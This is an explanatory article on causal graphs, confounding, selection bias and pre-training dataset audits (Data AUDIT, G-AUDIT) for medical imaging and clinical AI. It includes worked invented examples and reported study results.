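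*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) recommends setting out such differences in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) uses these graphs to sort dataset biases by the remedies they allow. Both papers argue from worked examples rather than experiments.

### Nodes, arrows and paths

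Each node in the graph is a variable, such as the disease, the scanner or the label. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with everything else held constant, would change the probabilities of B's values. Leaving out the arrow means claiming that A has no direct effect on B.

A path is any series of arrows that connects two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Correlation can pass along an open path but not along a blocked one. Three basic shapes determine which paths are open, and Castro and colleagues illustrate them with skin cancer:

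| Shape | Example | Are the outer variables correlated? | And among people with the same value of the middle variable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | sunlight → cell damage → skin cancer | Yes | No |
| Common cause | cell damage ← sunlight → vitamin D | Yes | No |
| Collider | sunlight → cell damage ← genetic predisposition | No | Yes |

The collider, a variable caused by two others, is the least intuitive structure. For example, sun exposure and genetic predisposition can both damage skin cells. The two are unrelated in the whole population, but among people with damaged skin cells, those who got little sun are more likely to have a genetic predisposition, since something must have caused the damage.

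A longer path is open unless a variable along it blocks it. A collider blocks a path until an analyst selects on the collider or one of its effects. If the middle variable is a link in a chain or a common cause, comparing only people with the same value of that variable blocks the path. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are independent.

The graph also predicts the effects of interventions. Vitamin D levels predict cell damage because sunlight affects both, but according to this graph, taking a vitamin D supplement would not affect the damage. A network could use vitamin D levels to predict damage as long as most people got their vitamin D from the sun. If supplements became popular, the network's predictions would get worse, even though the arrow from sunlight to damage would stay the same.

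### Whether the disease leads to the image

For an imaging task, the most important arrow is the one between the image and the label. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. If a photograph of a mole is labelled with a biopsy result, an edit would not change the label, because the laboratory examines tissue, not the photograph. The disease causes both the biopsy result and the mole's appearance, so the network has to infer a cause from its effect, which makes the task anticausal. If the label is a dermatologist's verdict on the photograph, or a radiologist's outline of a tumour on a scan, an edit could change it, so the image causes the label and the task is causal.

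Labels taken from radiology reports, as in many chest X-ray collections, are harder to classify because the radiologist looked at the image but may also have known the patient's blood test results.

The causal direction affects which methods can work. Developers often want to learn from a few labelled scans and many unlabelled ones. In an anticausal task, the disease shapes the images, so how unlabelled images cluster can carry information about the disease. In a causal task such as outlining tumours, extra scans without outlines don't show how radiologists draw them. Castro and colleagues conclude that unlabelled scans offer little fundamental help in causal tasks, although they knew of no study that had tested this systematically in medical imaging. The direction also matters when auditing a dataset. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) measures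 how visible an attribute is in the data differently for causal and anticausal tasks.

### Graphs for the marker, the drain and the ruler

In simplified form, these graphs describe how the three cues from the earlier cases became linked to disease:

| Cue | Graph | Origin of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital marker | marker ← hospital → pneumonia | Common cause |
| Chest drain | pneumothorax → diagnosis → drain | Effect of the disease |
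| Ruler | melanoma → appearance of the mole → doctor's suspicion → ruler | Effect of the disease |

The arrow from hospital to pneumonia means that patients in one hospital's intake are more likely to have pneumonia than patients in the other's, not that the hospital makes people ill. The hospital also determines the marker, so it is a common cause of the marker and pneumonia, which is confounding in the strict sense.

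In the drain and ruler graphs, the disease itself leads to the cue, so there is no confounder for a developer to adjust for. The useful remedies are to collect images taken before treatment, in the case of the drain, and to photograph either all moles with a ruler or all moles without one.

Restricting the data to patients with a drain can create a new spurious correlation. Doctors also use drains to remove fluid from around the lungs, so the drain is a collider between pneumothorax and fluid. Among patients with drains, those without a pneumothorax are more likely to have fluid, so a network could learn to treat fluid as evidence against pneumothorax.

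A real case can contain several of these paths. A family history of melanoma raises the risk of the disease and may also make the doctor more suspicious, so it adds a true common cause to the ruler's graph.

### Adjusting for the hospital

In this invented example, two hospitals contribute 1,000 X-rays each. At Hospital A, 30% of the images show pneumonia and 90% have a marker. At Hospital B, 2% show pneumonia and 10% have a marker. Within each hospital, the marker is independent of the disease.

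| | With marker | Pneumonia among these | Without marker | Pneumonia among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 270 (30%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Hospital B | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 272 (27.2%) | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) |

In the combined data, pneumonia is almost six times as common with the marker as without it. A rule that predicts pneumonia whenever the marker is present has a sensitivity of 272/320, or 85%, and a specificity of 952/1,680, or 57%. Its AUC is therefore 0.71, although it is exactly 0.5 within each hospital.

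The correlation travels along the path marker ← hospital → pneumonia. This is a backdoor path, meaning that it begins with an arrow into the marker. Backdoor adjustment blocks such paths by comparing images within each hospital and then averaging the results, with each hospital weighted by its share of all images:

P(pneumonia | do(marker = m)) = Σₕ P(pneumonia | marker = m, hospital = h) × P(hospital = h)

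The term "do" means that someone sets the marker by hand instead of observing it. The formula gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16% with or without the marker. Adding or removing a marker would not change anyone's risk of pneumonia.

A developer can apply the same idea to the training data to keep a network from learning the marker, weighting the images so that both hospitals have a prevalence of 16%. Each pneumonia image from hospital A then counts as 0.53 images and each one from hospital B as 8. The marker no longer predicts the disease, but half of the total weight for pneumonia now comes from 20 X-rays from hospital B. If hospital B had no pneumonia cases at all, as in the COVID-19 datasets with one source per class, no weighting could fix the problem.

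If nobody had recorded the hospital, only the bottom row of the table would remain: 272 images with pneumonia and 728 without it among those with a marker, and 48 and 952 among those without a marker. A single hospital could produce the same numbers if its staff used the marker to tag urgent cases and attached it to 85% of X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 43% of the others. The marker would then be an effect of the disease, and differences between hospitals would not explain the link.

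Any calculation that uses only these four counts must give the same answer for both situations. The two situations need different corrections, so no such calculation can determine which correction is right. More images of the same kind would only make the four percentages more precise.

### How selection creates a correlation

Two traits can also become correlated even if neither causes the other and they have no common cause. In another invented example, 1,000 patients have chest X-rays. Of these patients, 20% have pneumonia and 20% have a pacemaker, independently of each other, so 40 have both. The hospital archives an X-ray for research only if the patient has at least one of the two.

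| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, pacemaker | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| All patients, no pacemaker | 160 | 640 | 20% |
| Archive, pacemaker | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Archive, no pacemaker | 160 | 0 | 100% |

In the archive, every patient without a pacemaker has pneumonia, because otherwise their X-ray would not be there. The rule "no pacemaker means pneumonia" is right for 320 of the 360 archived images (89%) and has an AUC of 0.90. Among all 1,000 patients, it is right for the same 320 (32%), and its AUC is 0.5.

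In the graph pneumonia → archived ← pacemaker, being archived is a collider because both pneumonia and pacemakers affect it. Anyone who trains on the archive has selected on this collider without noticing, which can create a spurious correlation between pneumonia and pacemakers. Statisticians call this collider bias, a form of selection bias, and Berkson's paradox is the classic example.

The developer can't adjust for a common cause here, since none exists. But the hospital could have prevented the problem by also keeping a random tenth of the X-rays with neither trait. That would add 64 images, and counting each one ten times would bring the share with pneumonia among patients without a pacemaker back to 160 in 800, or 20%. This correction requires the hospital to record its selection rule and keep some images of every kind.

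### Who gets a scan, on which device and why

Acquisition bias arises because hospitals don't image people at random. Doctors decide who needs a scan, staff choose the machine, and someone later decides which images to keep. Each decision can create a correlation between features of the image and the diagnosis.

Castro and colleagues point out that skin-cancer datasets with biopsy labels don't represent pigmented moles in general, because doctors biopsy only moles that look suspicious. If doctors chose only by the mole's appearance in the image, the relation between image and diagnosis would in principle stay intact, though the training data would contain few ordinary moles. But selection can create a false correlation between image and diagnosis if both affect it, directly or through their causes. This could happen if doctors also consider family history.

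*Stable but Wrong* (2026) shows that selection alone can create a spurious correlation. Its researchers drew 433 real chest X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest, 218 showing an enlarged heart and 215 normal. For training and validation, they chose only enlarged hearts imaged with the beam entering from the front and only normal hearts imaged with it entering from the back. The direction of the beam therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, although nobody had altered any image. The researchers reserved real images that broke this pattern for the test set. The experiment was deliberately extreme, and the paper uses it only as a motivating example.

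The choice of device can reflect the disease, as with the portable X-ray machines that hospitals use for patients too ill to stand. It can also reflect the purpose of the scan. In an example from Castro and colleagues, researchers train a network to outline brain tumours on high-resolution scans from a 3-tesla research machine, mostly of older patients. Clinics then use the network on scans from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines, with patients of other ages. Matching the image quality would solve only part of this problem, because brain size and the mix of tumours also vary with age.

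A single dataset can combine all these mechanisms. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) describes a synthetic medical database for testing AI systems that do research. The true causes are known because the developers wrote the equations. Body mass index affects both disease severity and one protein, so the link between that protein and the disease is confounded. A second protein is an effect of the disease. The database can also restrict scans to participants in the top 20% on a score. If that score depends on disease severity and a third protein, the two can correlate among the people scanned. A program that only searches for correlations might identify all three proteins as promising drug targets.

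### Three kinds of dataset bias and their remedies

Jones and colleagues consider datasets that contain several groups of patients, defined by sex, age or location, for example. They divide the content of an image into features caused by the disease and features that reveal the group. If the groups are hospitals, traces of the scanner belong to the second kind. A dataset is unbiased in their sense if:

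P(label | disease features, group features) = P(label | disease features)

In other words, once the network has taken the signs of disease into account, knowing the group doesn't help it predict the label. The equation can fail because the group is linked to how common the disease is, to how it looks, or to how people label it. Jones and colleagues give one acceptable and one unfair example of each:

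| Bias | Acceptable link | Unfair link | Remedy for the unfair link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: the disease is more common in one group | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics changes how common a disease appears in each racial group | Collect more data, rebalance the groups, or train the network to ignore the group |
| Presentation: the same disease looks different | Breast density differs between men and women | Regions send patients for ultrasound at different stages of the disease | Collect better data; no general correction is known |
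| Annotation: similar patients get different labels | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | A program labels X-ray reports less accurately in one language | Relabel everything consistently, or make strong assumptions about the errors |

To decide whether a link is acceptable, they suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which hospitals will use the network and asking whether the link would still exist. Older people would still get Alzheimer's disease more often, so the network should use signs of age, and the developer might also supply the patient's age as an input. Adversarial training to hide age would make the network's predictions worse. In the skin example, the link comes from selection, because the data include only patients with access to a clinic, and adversarial training could help. However, the data alone can't show whether a difference in prevalence is acceptable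 or unfair.

Presentation bias may also explain why some corrections fail in experiments. In CIFAR-S, a benchmark for testing such corrections, some images are turned grey. Jones and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this changes how the objects look, so a network trained to ignore colour also loses information about the objects.

Castro and colleagues had earlier divided the differences between training data and data in use in a similar way. If only the prevalence differs and the developer knows both values, weighting the training images can correct for it. For a disease present in 50% of training images but 5% of patients, each positive image gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and each negative one 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. They found no comparable fix for changes in how the disease looks or how people label it. For differences between scanners, developers can standardise brightness and resolution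 or try to train the model to use features that are the same on every machine.

These problems can occur together. The hospitals in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues differed in prevalence and labelling, and probably in how sick their patients looked on the X-rays. Equalising prevalence addresses only the first difference. Jones and colleagues knew of no image-analysis method that could handle acceptable and unfair links at the same time.

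### When hiding the group helps

Methods that remove group information from a network have often failed to outperform ordinary training. Jones and Glocker (2025) give a mathematical reason in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. Suppose ordinary training makes a network use group features because they help predict the label. If the test data have the same distribution as the training data, those features help there too, and removing them discards useful information. Removing group information can therefore improve performance only if the bias is absent or different where the network is used. The proof assumes ideal training with unlimited data, but its result is consistent with the performance of the adversarial pneumonia classifier described earlier, which did worse on internal data and better at another hospital.

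The benefit also depends on how clearly an image reveals the group. Jones and Glocker report how well classifiers could identify patients' age, sex, race or skin type across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the back of the eye to 0.986 for sex in Boston chest X-rays. For chest X-rays, the AUC was above 0.9 for every attribute tested.

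This matters because a network can treat two groups differently only if it can distinguish them. Its prediction for an image x is an average over the possible groups a:

P(label | x) = Σₐ P(label | x, a) × P(a | x)

Suppose two groups are the same size, and a given image is truly positive 60% of the time in each. In one group, a quarter of the positive cases are mislabelled as negative, so only 45% of its labels are positive. If the image reveals the group, the network will call patients in the mislabelled group negative. If it doesn't, the network learns the average rate of 52.5% and correctly calls patients in both groups positive.

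An experiment gave results consistent with this. The researchers mislabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group and compared networks trained on the altered and the original labels. They found no significant loss of accuracy for combinations with an AUC below 0.9. Above that, results for the mislabelled group generally got worse as the groups became easier to identify. Hiding the group improved results for the disadvantaged group when the groups were easy to tell apart, but substantially worsened results for both groups when they were not.

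If X-rays clearly show which hospital they came from, a model trained on these images is likely to repeat one hospital's labelling errors mainly on that hospital's patients. This unequal harm is less likely if an audit finds no trace of the group, here the hospital, in the images, though the labels may still be wrong.

### What a graph can't settle

A graph is a set of assumptions, and different graphs can fit the same data. A chain and a common cause imply the same correlations, so we can't tell from data on the three variables which is right. For example, pneumonia may be more common at one hospital because seriously ill patients go there. The arrow would then run from the illness to the hospital, giving the chain pneumonia → hospital → marker. Comparing patients within each hospital blocks the path in both cases, so choosing the wrong graph would not affect the adjustment above. It would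 matter for predicting what happens when the hospital changes its admission policy.

Jones and colleagues conclude more generally that any dataset has opposing graphs that fit it equally well but call for different remedies. Every correction for bias therefore relies on causal assumptions, even if its developers never state them.

Those assumptions have to come from people who know how the data came about. Castro and colleagues recommend six steps:

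1. Gather information on how people collected and labelled the data.
2. Decide whether the image leads to the label or the disease leads to the image.
3. Look for differences between the datasets in patients, prevalence, the look of the disease and labelling.
4. Check for differences in scanners and settings.
5. Work out whether selection depended on the images, the labels or both.
6. Draw the whole graph.

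Experts may still disagree about which causal graph is correct. If a very experienced doctor's label for an image almost always matches the biopsy, the label could count as an effect of the image or as a stand-in for the disease. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct answer, and they want developers to publish their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

A graph also omits any node that nobody thought of. Broad nodes help somewhat. At Mount Sinai, nobody knew in advance that the emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours, but an arrow from "department" to "image" would have covered this and every other difference between the departments. Castro and colleagues also allow nodes that nobody can measure, such as a manufacturer's secret image processing. A developer could acknowledge unknown causes by adding a node called "unknown" with arrows to everything,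 but this would leave open paths that no adjustment can block, so the graph would no longer support any claim that the data are free of confounding.

### Testing for hidden confounders with data from many hospitals

A dataset from one setting can't show whether a hidden confounder is present, so analysts usually rely on sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong one would have to be to change a conclusion. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) shows that data from many sites can sometimes be used to test for hidden confounding directly.

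Given a treatment, an outcome and some recorded common causes, we can ask whether an unrecorded common cause remains. Suppose doctors give a drug more often to sicker patients, who recover less often, and nobody recorded how sick anyone was. Anna and Ben are patients at the same hospital. If Ben got the drug, their hospital is more likely to be one with very sick patients, so Anna is more likely to be very sick too. Ben's treatment therefore helps predict Anna's recovery, even if we know whether she got the drug.

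Without a hidden confounder, this clue disappears. Ben's treatment still indicates how readily the hospital prescribes the drug, but that affects Anna's recovery only through her own treatment, which we know. With T for treatment, Y for outcome and X for the recorded common causes, the test checks whether:

Y(Anna) is independent of T(Ben), given T(Anna), X(Anna) and X(Ben)

Under the paper's assumptions, this independence fails if and only if a hidden confounder exists. The procedure takes one such pair from each hospital, so the sample size of a single test is the number of hospitals, not the number of patients. Repeating the test with new pairs and combining the results makes it more sensitive.

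The test replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with several others:

- All hospitals share the same causal graph, the outcome doesn't influence the treatment, and the recorded variables really are common causes of both.
- The hospitals must differ in how they choose treatments or in how common the hidden cause is.
- Prescribing habits, patients' sickness and the quality of care must vary independently of each other. If hospitals that prescribe more also have better nurses, the test can raise a false alarm.
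- Different effects must not happen to cancel each other out.

In simulations, the test detected hidden confounding more often when the confounding was stronger and when there were more sites. With 500 simulated sites and no confounding, its false alarm rate stayed at the intended 5%. An older test raised more and more false alarms once the sites' outcomes also differed for other reasons.

Karlsson and Krijthe also used records of American twin births, with states as the sites and an artificial treatment and outcome. The test worked when the hidden confounding caused a large enough bias. But with one confounder missing, it was less likely to detect a problem when four others were recorded than when two were. They think the test loses power as it accounts for more variables.

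According to the paper, a positive result means hidden confounding, sites whose characteristics vary together, or both, while a negative result means no hidden confounding. The claim about negative results is too strong when there are few sites, because the test may have missed the confounding. With only the two hospitals in the invented marker example, the test would be useless.

The test is also harder to apply to images because its treatment is a single variable. A developer would have to choose one feature of the image, such as the presence of a marker. The test might then show that the marker and the diagnosis share an unrecorded cause, but it would not search the pixels for a shortcut that nobody had named. Karlsson and Krijthe urge caution in high-stakes settings because the research is at an early stage. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*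 (2025) develops another test from the same principle, with the stated aim of refuting, rather than proving, the claim that no confounder remains.

In recordings of an expert at work, such as a driver, earlier data can sometimes be used in place of data from multiple sites. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* distinguishes hidden influences that the expert noticed from random disturbances that the expert did not, such as gusts of wind. If a disturbance fades after a known number of steps, history older than that is unrelated to the current disturbance but still helps to predict the current situation. A program can use this older history to estimate how the expert responds to the situation without the disturbance distorting the estimate. The method also assumes that the disturbance adds to the expert's action, and it works less well the longer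 a disturbance lasts. It can't recover what only the expert saw, so the program has to guess that from the recorded history.

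## Auditing a dataset before training

A dataset audit measures how strongly the variables in a causal graph are linked, which the graph itself doesn't show. It does this for recorded attributes, such as the camera, the clinic or the patient's age. The aim is to find, before training, attributes that a network could use as shortcuts.

In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) proposed a procedure for auditing medical image datasets before training. Much of the same team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then extended it to text and tables as G-AUDIT. They score each attribute for utility and detectability, and treat it as a likely shortcut if both scores are high.

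A developer has to audit a dataset only once for each task, but has to repeat an audit of a trained model for every new model. The dataset audit can also show whether the test data contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, in which case testing would not reveal that a model relies on them.

### Utility and detectability

Utility measures how much an attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

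MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or the uncertainty about it before observing the attribute A. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains after observing A. Entropy in bits is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible label.

In the invented mole example at the start, 500 of the 1,000 collected images show a malignant mole, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Malignant moles appear in 80% of the 500 images with a ruler and 20% of the 500 without one. In both groups, the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits. The ruler's utility is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. In the new clinic, where half the images in each group show a malignant mole, its utility is 0.

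The raw score can be misleadingly high when an attribute has many values. For example, if each patient number occurs only once, the number appears to determine the diagnosis perfectly. Drenkow and colleagues therefore normalise the score and correct it for chance, so that 0 means the attribute gives no more information about the label than chance would produce, and 1 means it determines the label.

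An auditor can calculate utility from the labels and metadata alone. But a diagnostic network usually receives only the image, so it can't exploit an attribute that leaves no trace in it. Detectability measures how well a network can recover an attribute from the input.

The ruler is a danger because it is both informative and visible. Suppose the mole dataset also records whether the clinic later booked surgery. The booking would have high utility, but it can't have affected a photograph taken weeks earlier. The camera's orientation may be obvious from the image, but it doesn't help the network if each orientation is as common among malignant moles as among benign ones.

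### Separating the attribute from the disease

To measure detectability, the auditor trains networks to predict the attribute:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts, such as three.
2. Train a predictor on all the parts except one, and apply it to the part left out.
3. Repeat this until every image has a prediction from a network that did not see it in training.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the true and predicted values of the attribute, again normalised and corrected for chance.

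The surgery example shows a flaw in this simple version. A network can recognise many malignant moles, and clinics book surgery for most of them, so the network could predict the bookings fairly well. The booking would then seem detectable, even though the network had detected only the disease.

Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with an "invisible artifact". They left the images unchanged but added a random tag to the metadata, more often for malignant moles than for benign ones. When the link between tag and malignancy was reasonably strong, networks predicted the tag well above chance. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of malignant and 20% of benign images have the tag, and a network judges malignancy correctly 75% of the time. If it answers "tagged" whenever it judges a mole malignant and "untagged" otherwise, it is right about the tag in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of cases.

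Looking only at images with the same diagnosis removes this effect. Among malignant moles, the network's answers are unrelated to the tag. *Data AUDIT* therefore uses the conditional mutual information, where Â is the predicted attribute:

CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

For the invisible tag, every confidence interval for this quantity included zero. G-AUDIT achieves the same end by training separate predictors for each value of the label, such as one set for malignant images and another for benign ones, so differences between the two diagnoses can't help either set.

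This correction is appropriate when the disease affects the image. It can backfire when the image affects the label, because the attribute may affect the label too. The label is then a collider, and holding it fixed can create an association between the image and the attribute. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of trauma wounds and a disease that both raise mortality. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had the disease, so signs of disease would appear to predict the absence of wounds. For such tasks, G-AUDIT uses predictors trained on all labels together. The developer therefore has to know whether the label affects the image or the image affects the label, or run both versions and compare them.

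Holding the diagnosis fixed reduces sensitivity only slightly, at least for artificial marks. Pavlak and colleagues added progressively fainter random noise to some images. Down to a standard deviation of 0.05, the predictors detected the noise perfectly and its detectability was at least 0.997. At 0.01, their AUC was 0.71 and detectability was 0.05, still significantly different from chance. At 0.001, both were at chance.

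They also tried 36 combinations of artefact and strength of link to the diagnosis, and the test flagged 32 as visible. The other four all involved light JPEG compression, which changed the AUC of the diagnostic networks by an average of only 0.0003. Among artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.80. That supports using both scores together, although they are not independent, because detectability fell as utility rose.

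### Estimating the worst-case loss

A utility of 0.05 means little to a doctor or a certifier. Drenkow and colleagues translate it into a possible loss of AUC with an optional calibration, which uses a synthetic watermark instead of the real attribute:

1. Assign a watermark to every malignant image and to no benign one. Its utility is then 1.
2. Reverse the assignment for a random share of the images, always less than half. The larger the share, the lower the utility.
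3. Insert the watermark in the same position in each assigned image, so that any network can detect it, and train a diagnostic network on the result.
4. Test this network on images in which the watermark is linked to the diagnosis as in training.
5. Test it again on images in which every benign mole has the watermark and no malignant one does. The worst-case loss is the difference between the two AUCs.

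The developer repeats this for different shares to plot loss against utility, then reads off the loss at the real attribute's utility.

Even a weak link between an artefact and the diagnosis can cause a large drop in performance. If half the images are malignant, reversing the watermark assignment for 37% of the images leaves a watermark that matches the diagnosis 63% of the time and has a utility of about 0.05. A network that relies partly on this watermark does slightly better on the ordinary test, but in the reversed test the watermark is wrong for every image. In an earlier experiment with strong JPEG compression as the artefact, Pavlak and colleagues found that the AUC on the reversed images fell below 0.5 as utility increased.

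Drenkow and colleagues call the figure an approximate upper bound. It is not a forecast, because a real correlation is more likely to weaken or vanish at a new clinic than to reverse completely, and most real attributes are harder to detect than a watermark. The true effect could still exceed the bound, because another network might rely on the same clue more heavily, and several attributes together could do more damage than any one alone.

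### Image size and year in skin photographs

The team audited ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions, for the task of separating malignant from benign lesions. The table also gives F1 scores for predicting each attribute, averaged equally over the attribute's possible values. The first F1 column is for the audit's own predictors, small ResNet18 networks. For the second, the researchers froze a larger network trained to diagnose the lesions and trained only a new last layer to predict the attribute.

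| Attribute | Detectability | Utility | F1, audit's predictors | F1, diagnostic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.862 | 0.052 | 0.952 | 0.981 |
| Image height | 0.887 | 0.050 | 0.918 | 0.948 |
| Image width | 0.865 | 0.048 | 0.510 | 0.583 |
| Age | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.292 | 0.334 |
| Position on the body | 0.169 | 0.012 | 0.288 | 0.624 |
| Sex | 0.168 | 0.003 | 0.736 | 0.768 |
| Skin colour | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.632 |

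The year and the original image size are the most suspicious attributes, ahead of the patient characteristics that fairness audits usually examine. For attributes with as much utility as year and image size, the calibration gave a worst-case AUC loss of about 0.2.

Drenkow and colleagues suggest that image size, which has no effect on whether a lesion is malignant, is a proxy for the camera or the clinic. They had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the networks couldn't measure the original width and must have used other traces of how the image was made.

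A network may still be able to detect an attribute that has a low detectability score in the table. For an attribute with two equally common values, a detectability of 0.168 means that a predictor is right about 74% of the time, which fits the F1 of 0.736 for sex. A network can therefore often tell a patient's sex from these images, and sex ranks low mainly because it provides almost no information about the diagnosis here.

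The diagnostic network also revealed more about every attribute than the audit's predictors did, most clearly about position on the body. Some of this difference may come from the disease, since different lesions can be more common on different parts of the body. But a larger network may also detect cues that a small one misses, in which case the audit would underestimate the risk.

Audit results from one collection of skin images don't carry over to another. Pavlak and colleagues audited HAM10000, which contains images from two sites, and had 7,387 images left after removing repeats of the same lesion. They ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink. They believed they were the first to document the source as a potential shortcut in that collection. Although skin colour ranked second in HAM10000, it had a utility of 0.000 in ISIC 2019.

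### Medical notes and intensive care records

G-AUDIT can use a language model in place of an image network. Drenkow and colleagues audited 5,201 passages from medical notes at Johns Hopkins, which annotators had labelled for language that stigmatises patients. Each passage consists of a key word and the ten words on either side of it. The key word "claims", for example, may express doubt in "the patient claims" but not in "insurance claims". The three tasks cover patients' credibility, their compliance with medical advice, and their appearance or demeanour.

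For compliance and appearance, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model is therefore more likely to learn that certain wording comes from surgery, for instance, than to use race or sex directly. It can still be unfair, because a model that treats specialties differently also treats patients differently by race and sex. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in the dataset were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

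It is unclear whether the text leads to the label or the other way round, so the team ran the audit both ways. The difference in detectability was fairly small. For the credibility task, all three attributes had low utility, but sex had the highest detectability of any attribute across the three tasks. Harrigian and colleagues, who created the dataset, had found the same exception in trained models, where sex in the credibility task was the only demographic attribute they could recover above baseline.

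The third audit used records of 34,386 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database, with 40 features for predicting death. Many of the most detectable attributes recorded that a measurement was missing. For example, the data marked a missing temperature with a negative number, which any model could detect. A missing measurement reflects the staff's decisions as well as the patient, and if hospitals order tests by different rules, a model could use the pattern of tests to identify the hospital.

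Drenkow and colleagues compared the detectability scores from six types of model with how well the same attributes could be recovered from a network trained to predict mortality. The rank correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.92. An auditor can therefore predict much of what a trained network will encode, but not whether the network will use it. The worst-case loss for some attributes was as high as 0.2.

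### Limits of the ranking

The audit by Drenkow and colleagues can find a cue only if the dataset has a column for it. They write that it would automatically find cues such as X-ray watermarks and chest drains, which researchers had discovered by hand, but the NIH and CheXpert collections originally had no column for drains. Similarly, the ISIC 2019 audit could not test for rulers or surgical ink because neither was among its seven attributes. Pavlak and colleagues could rank rulers and ink in HAM10000 because they added metadata that Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had already published.

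Missing metadata can also hide confounders from an audit. The ISIC audit excluded every image with a missing value for any attribute, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 25,331 remained. If one clinic never recorded age, the audit would drop all its images and miss any differences between that clinic and the others, which would remain in the training data. The intensive care results show that a missing value can itself be informative, so an audit of images should treat "not recorded" as its own value.

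A true sign of the disease is also useful and detectable, so high scores on both measures don't prove that an attribute is a shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues say that an expert has to make this distinction, and the right answer is not always obvious. In the intensive care data, treatment with a ventilator or drugs that raise blood pressure was highly detectable. These treatments reflect how ill a patient is, but like a chest drain, they also reflect a decision by staff. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and position on the body out of their ranking of concerns because they considered these attributes clinically relevant, whereas the later audit ranked all three.

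Utility also doesn't show why an attribute and a label are linked. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), which reports G-AUDIT's publication in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes skin images from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic treated mostly high-risk patients and the other was a general practice. One also regularly put rulers in its photographs to track how lesions grew. The clinic could then be a common cause of the ruler and the diagnosis. If doctors instead add a ruler because a mole looks worrying, the ruler is an effect of the disease. The utility could be 0.28 in both cases, but they need different remedies.

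The procedure also examines attributes one at a time. Pavlak and colleagues say so directly, and the formulas in G-AUDIT likewise contain a single attribute. This can count one problem several times, as it may have done for the year, height and width of the skin images if all three reflect the same change of camera. It can also miss a problem altogether. Consider an extreme invented case with 250 images in each row:

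| Clinic | Camera | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 250 of 250 |
| A | New | 0 of 250 |
| B | Old | 0 of 250 |
| B | New | 250 of 250 |

Half the images from each clinic and half the images from each camera are malignant, so clinic and camera each have a utility of 0 on their own, even though together they determine the diagnosis. An auditor could add combined attributes to the list, but 40 attributes already make 780 pairs.

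The tests of Data AUDIT and G-AUDIT described here all come from their developers. *ShortKit-ML*, which compares 12 related methods that look for shortcuts in a network's embeddings, gives a reason to be cautious about relying on any one detector. Three of the methods reported a shortcut in synthetic data that had none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated these false alarms but would have missed the smallest simulated effect, which only five methods detected. The comparison did not include G-AUDIT, and the 12 methods also need labels for the attributes they examine.

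### Checklists and collection rules

Before auditing a dataset, people have to decide which attributes to record. A confounder checklist is a list of features of the patients, equipment and procedures that could become linked to the label. For skin images, it should include the clinic, the camera, rulers, ink and the reason for the referral.

Checking such a list by hand mostly means comparing distributions. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to compare the test data with the patients the system is meant for. If developers divide the data into subsets by age, for instance, the mix of diagnoses may differ between age groups, but the mix of slide scanners should not. An expert has to judge which links are legitimate, and G-AUDIT also leaves that judgement to people. Comparing distributions doesn't measure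 whether a network can detect the scanner from the image.

A checklist can include cues that nobody has recorded but that a nurse or technician may know about, such as a machine that one department keeps for emergencies. An audit can test every column with little extra work, including ones that a panel of dermatologists might never think to list, such as the height of an image file. It makes sense to use the checklist to choose which columns to test and the audit to rank them.

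A rule for collecting data can prevent a spurious correlation that an audit would only find later. The two clinics could exchange cameras halfway through the study, or both could include the same type of ruler in every photograph of a mole. Dietterich advised randomising after his insect classifier learned to recognise bubbles, and this also helps against cues that nobody has listed.

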